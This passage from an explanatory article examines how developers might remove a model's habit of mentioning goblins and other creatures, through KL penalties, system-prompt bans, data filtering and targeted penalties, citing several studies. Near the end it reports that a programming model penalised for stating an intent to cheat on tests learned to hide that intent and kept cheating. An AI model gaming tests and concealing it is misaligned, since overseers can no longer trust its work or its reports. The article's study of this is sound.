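where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the logit in the reference model. Suppose goblins appeared in 0.1% of the reference model's answers and now appear in 4%. The logits differ by about 3.7, so with $\beta=0.04$ the pull is as strong as a fine of about 0.15 on the advantage of each answer that mentions one.

The effect of a KL penalty on a habit depends on the reference model. If the reference is a model from before the habit arose, the penalty pulls the habit back towards its original rate. But if developers start a new stage of training with the latest model as the reference, the difference in logits starts at zero. The penalty then works against removing the habit, because any reduction is a departure from the reference. Neither effect occurs in runs without a KL penalty.

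Even a deliberate penalty works slowly on a rare habit, because the model is penalised only when it produces the behaviour. When the penalty is a small part of a reward that varies for other reasons, the habit's rate falls at a speed roughly proportional to the square of that rate. Reducing it from 0.5% to 0.25% then takes about twice as much training as reducing it from 1% to 0.5%. A habit that appears in one answer in a thousand can still reach many users.

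Later training can also remove a habit without explicitly penalising it. When Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait,", reinforcement learning on maths removed the word. The word may have slightly lowered the chance of success, or updates to other parts of the answers may have displaced it. Developers cannot count on later training to remove a habit unless the habit lowers reward or the new training teaches an alternative.

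### Changing the prompt

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers fell. If Nerdy users had then received answers like everyone else's, mentions of "goblin" across ChatGPT would have dropped by about two-thirds. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly, but it didn't change the model.

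GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. Such an instruction works only where it is present. Arena ran GPT-5.5 without it, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove it.

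A prompt can also change more than its writers intend. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a test in which GPT-5.5 had to say in one word whether goblins were good or bad. It answered "Bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "Good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. That prompt contains many other instructions, so the ban on creatures may not have caused the change.

Goblins still appeared in ChatGPT's replies after these changes. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) lists examples from a conversation about a presentation, including a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "filesystem goblin". One long conversation is poor evidence of how common the habit was, because a model's earlier replies are part of its input and it tends to continue in the same style. A commenter on the *Goblin Mode* post told GPT-5.5 that the goblins were welcome, and they then appeared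 in every other turn.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's later models kept the habit of mentioning goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a September 2026 forum thread in which someone asked whether GPT-6 Astra's writing had begun to bother people, but a general complaint about style doesn't show that the habit persisted.

### Filtering the training data

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, filtering often works badly against a habit that spreads through examples.

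Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing a targeted 10% did not make the model say it less.

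Deleting the symbols for bold type from every training example did not reduce the share of the model's answers that used bold. Training only on coding problems still brought out most of the habits, though some were weaker and refusals did not increase.

Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona before fine-tuning began, so almost any examples of an assistant at work could bring out the whole persona. However, their experiment was a rough imitation of real fine-tuning. The resulting model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3, so they could have missed small effects of filtering.

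The same methods worked when the source of a habit was narrow. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and it gave misaligned answers to 18.72% of test questions. Removing half the data at random reduced this rate to 13.94%. Removing a half selected by a language model, which included 97.3% of the risky examples, reduced it to zero.

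Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that replacing the answers that carry a habit works better than deleting them. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had led one of the two models to mention a date. When the researchers used Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the confusion about dates went away, but it hardly changed when they dropped the 734 prompts. The results were similar for blackmail, with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that after deletion, related behaviour in the remaining examples still teaches the habit, though it does not know exactly which features of the data are responsible.

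Under the earlier formula for imitation, training on a replacement answer without the habit makes the habit less likely in situations where it would otherwise appear. If the answer is deleted instead, the model's behaviour in those situations depends on what it has learned elsewhere. OpenAI might therefore do better to rewrite answers that mention goblins than to discard them. Rewriting does not always work, as the failure with bold type shows. Removing the bold symbols left the rest of each answer unchanged, including the headings and tidy structure that usually accompany bold, whereas Google DeepMind replaced whole answers with another model's.

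The goblin habit probably falls between these cases. It had a narrower source than an assistant's general manner does, since OpenAI could identify a particular reward and list the words. But the raccoons and pigeons suggest that the model had learned a kind of metaphor and not just two words, so filtering out a fixed list of words could leave the habit in place.

### Penalising the habit

Training directly against a habit has had clearer results when the target was specific wording. It nearly eliminated Clay and colleagues' film line and removed most of the overused phrases that Paech and colleagues listed.

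A model trained with a penalty learns to avoid whatever the penalty detects. When OpenAI penalised a programming model for stating its intention to cheat on tests, the model learned to hide that intention and kept cheating. The equivalent risk with goblins is milder. A model penalised for mentioning one creature might switch to another, or to a different stock metaphor. To find out, developers would have to count all creature metaphors before and after the penalty, including those about creatures that were not penalised.
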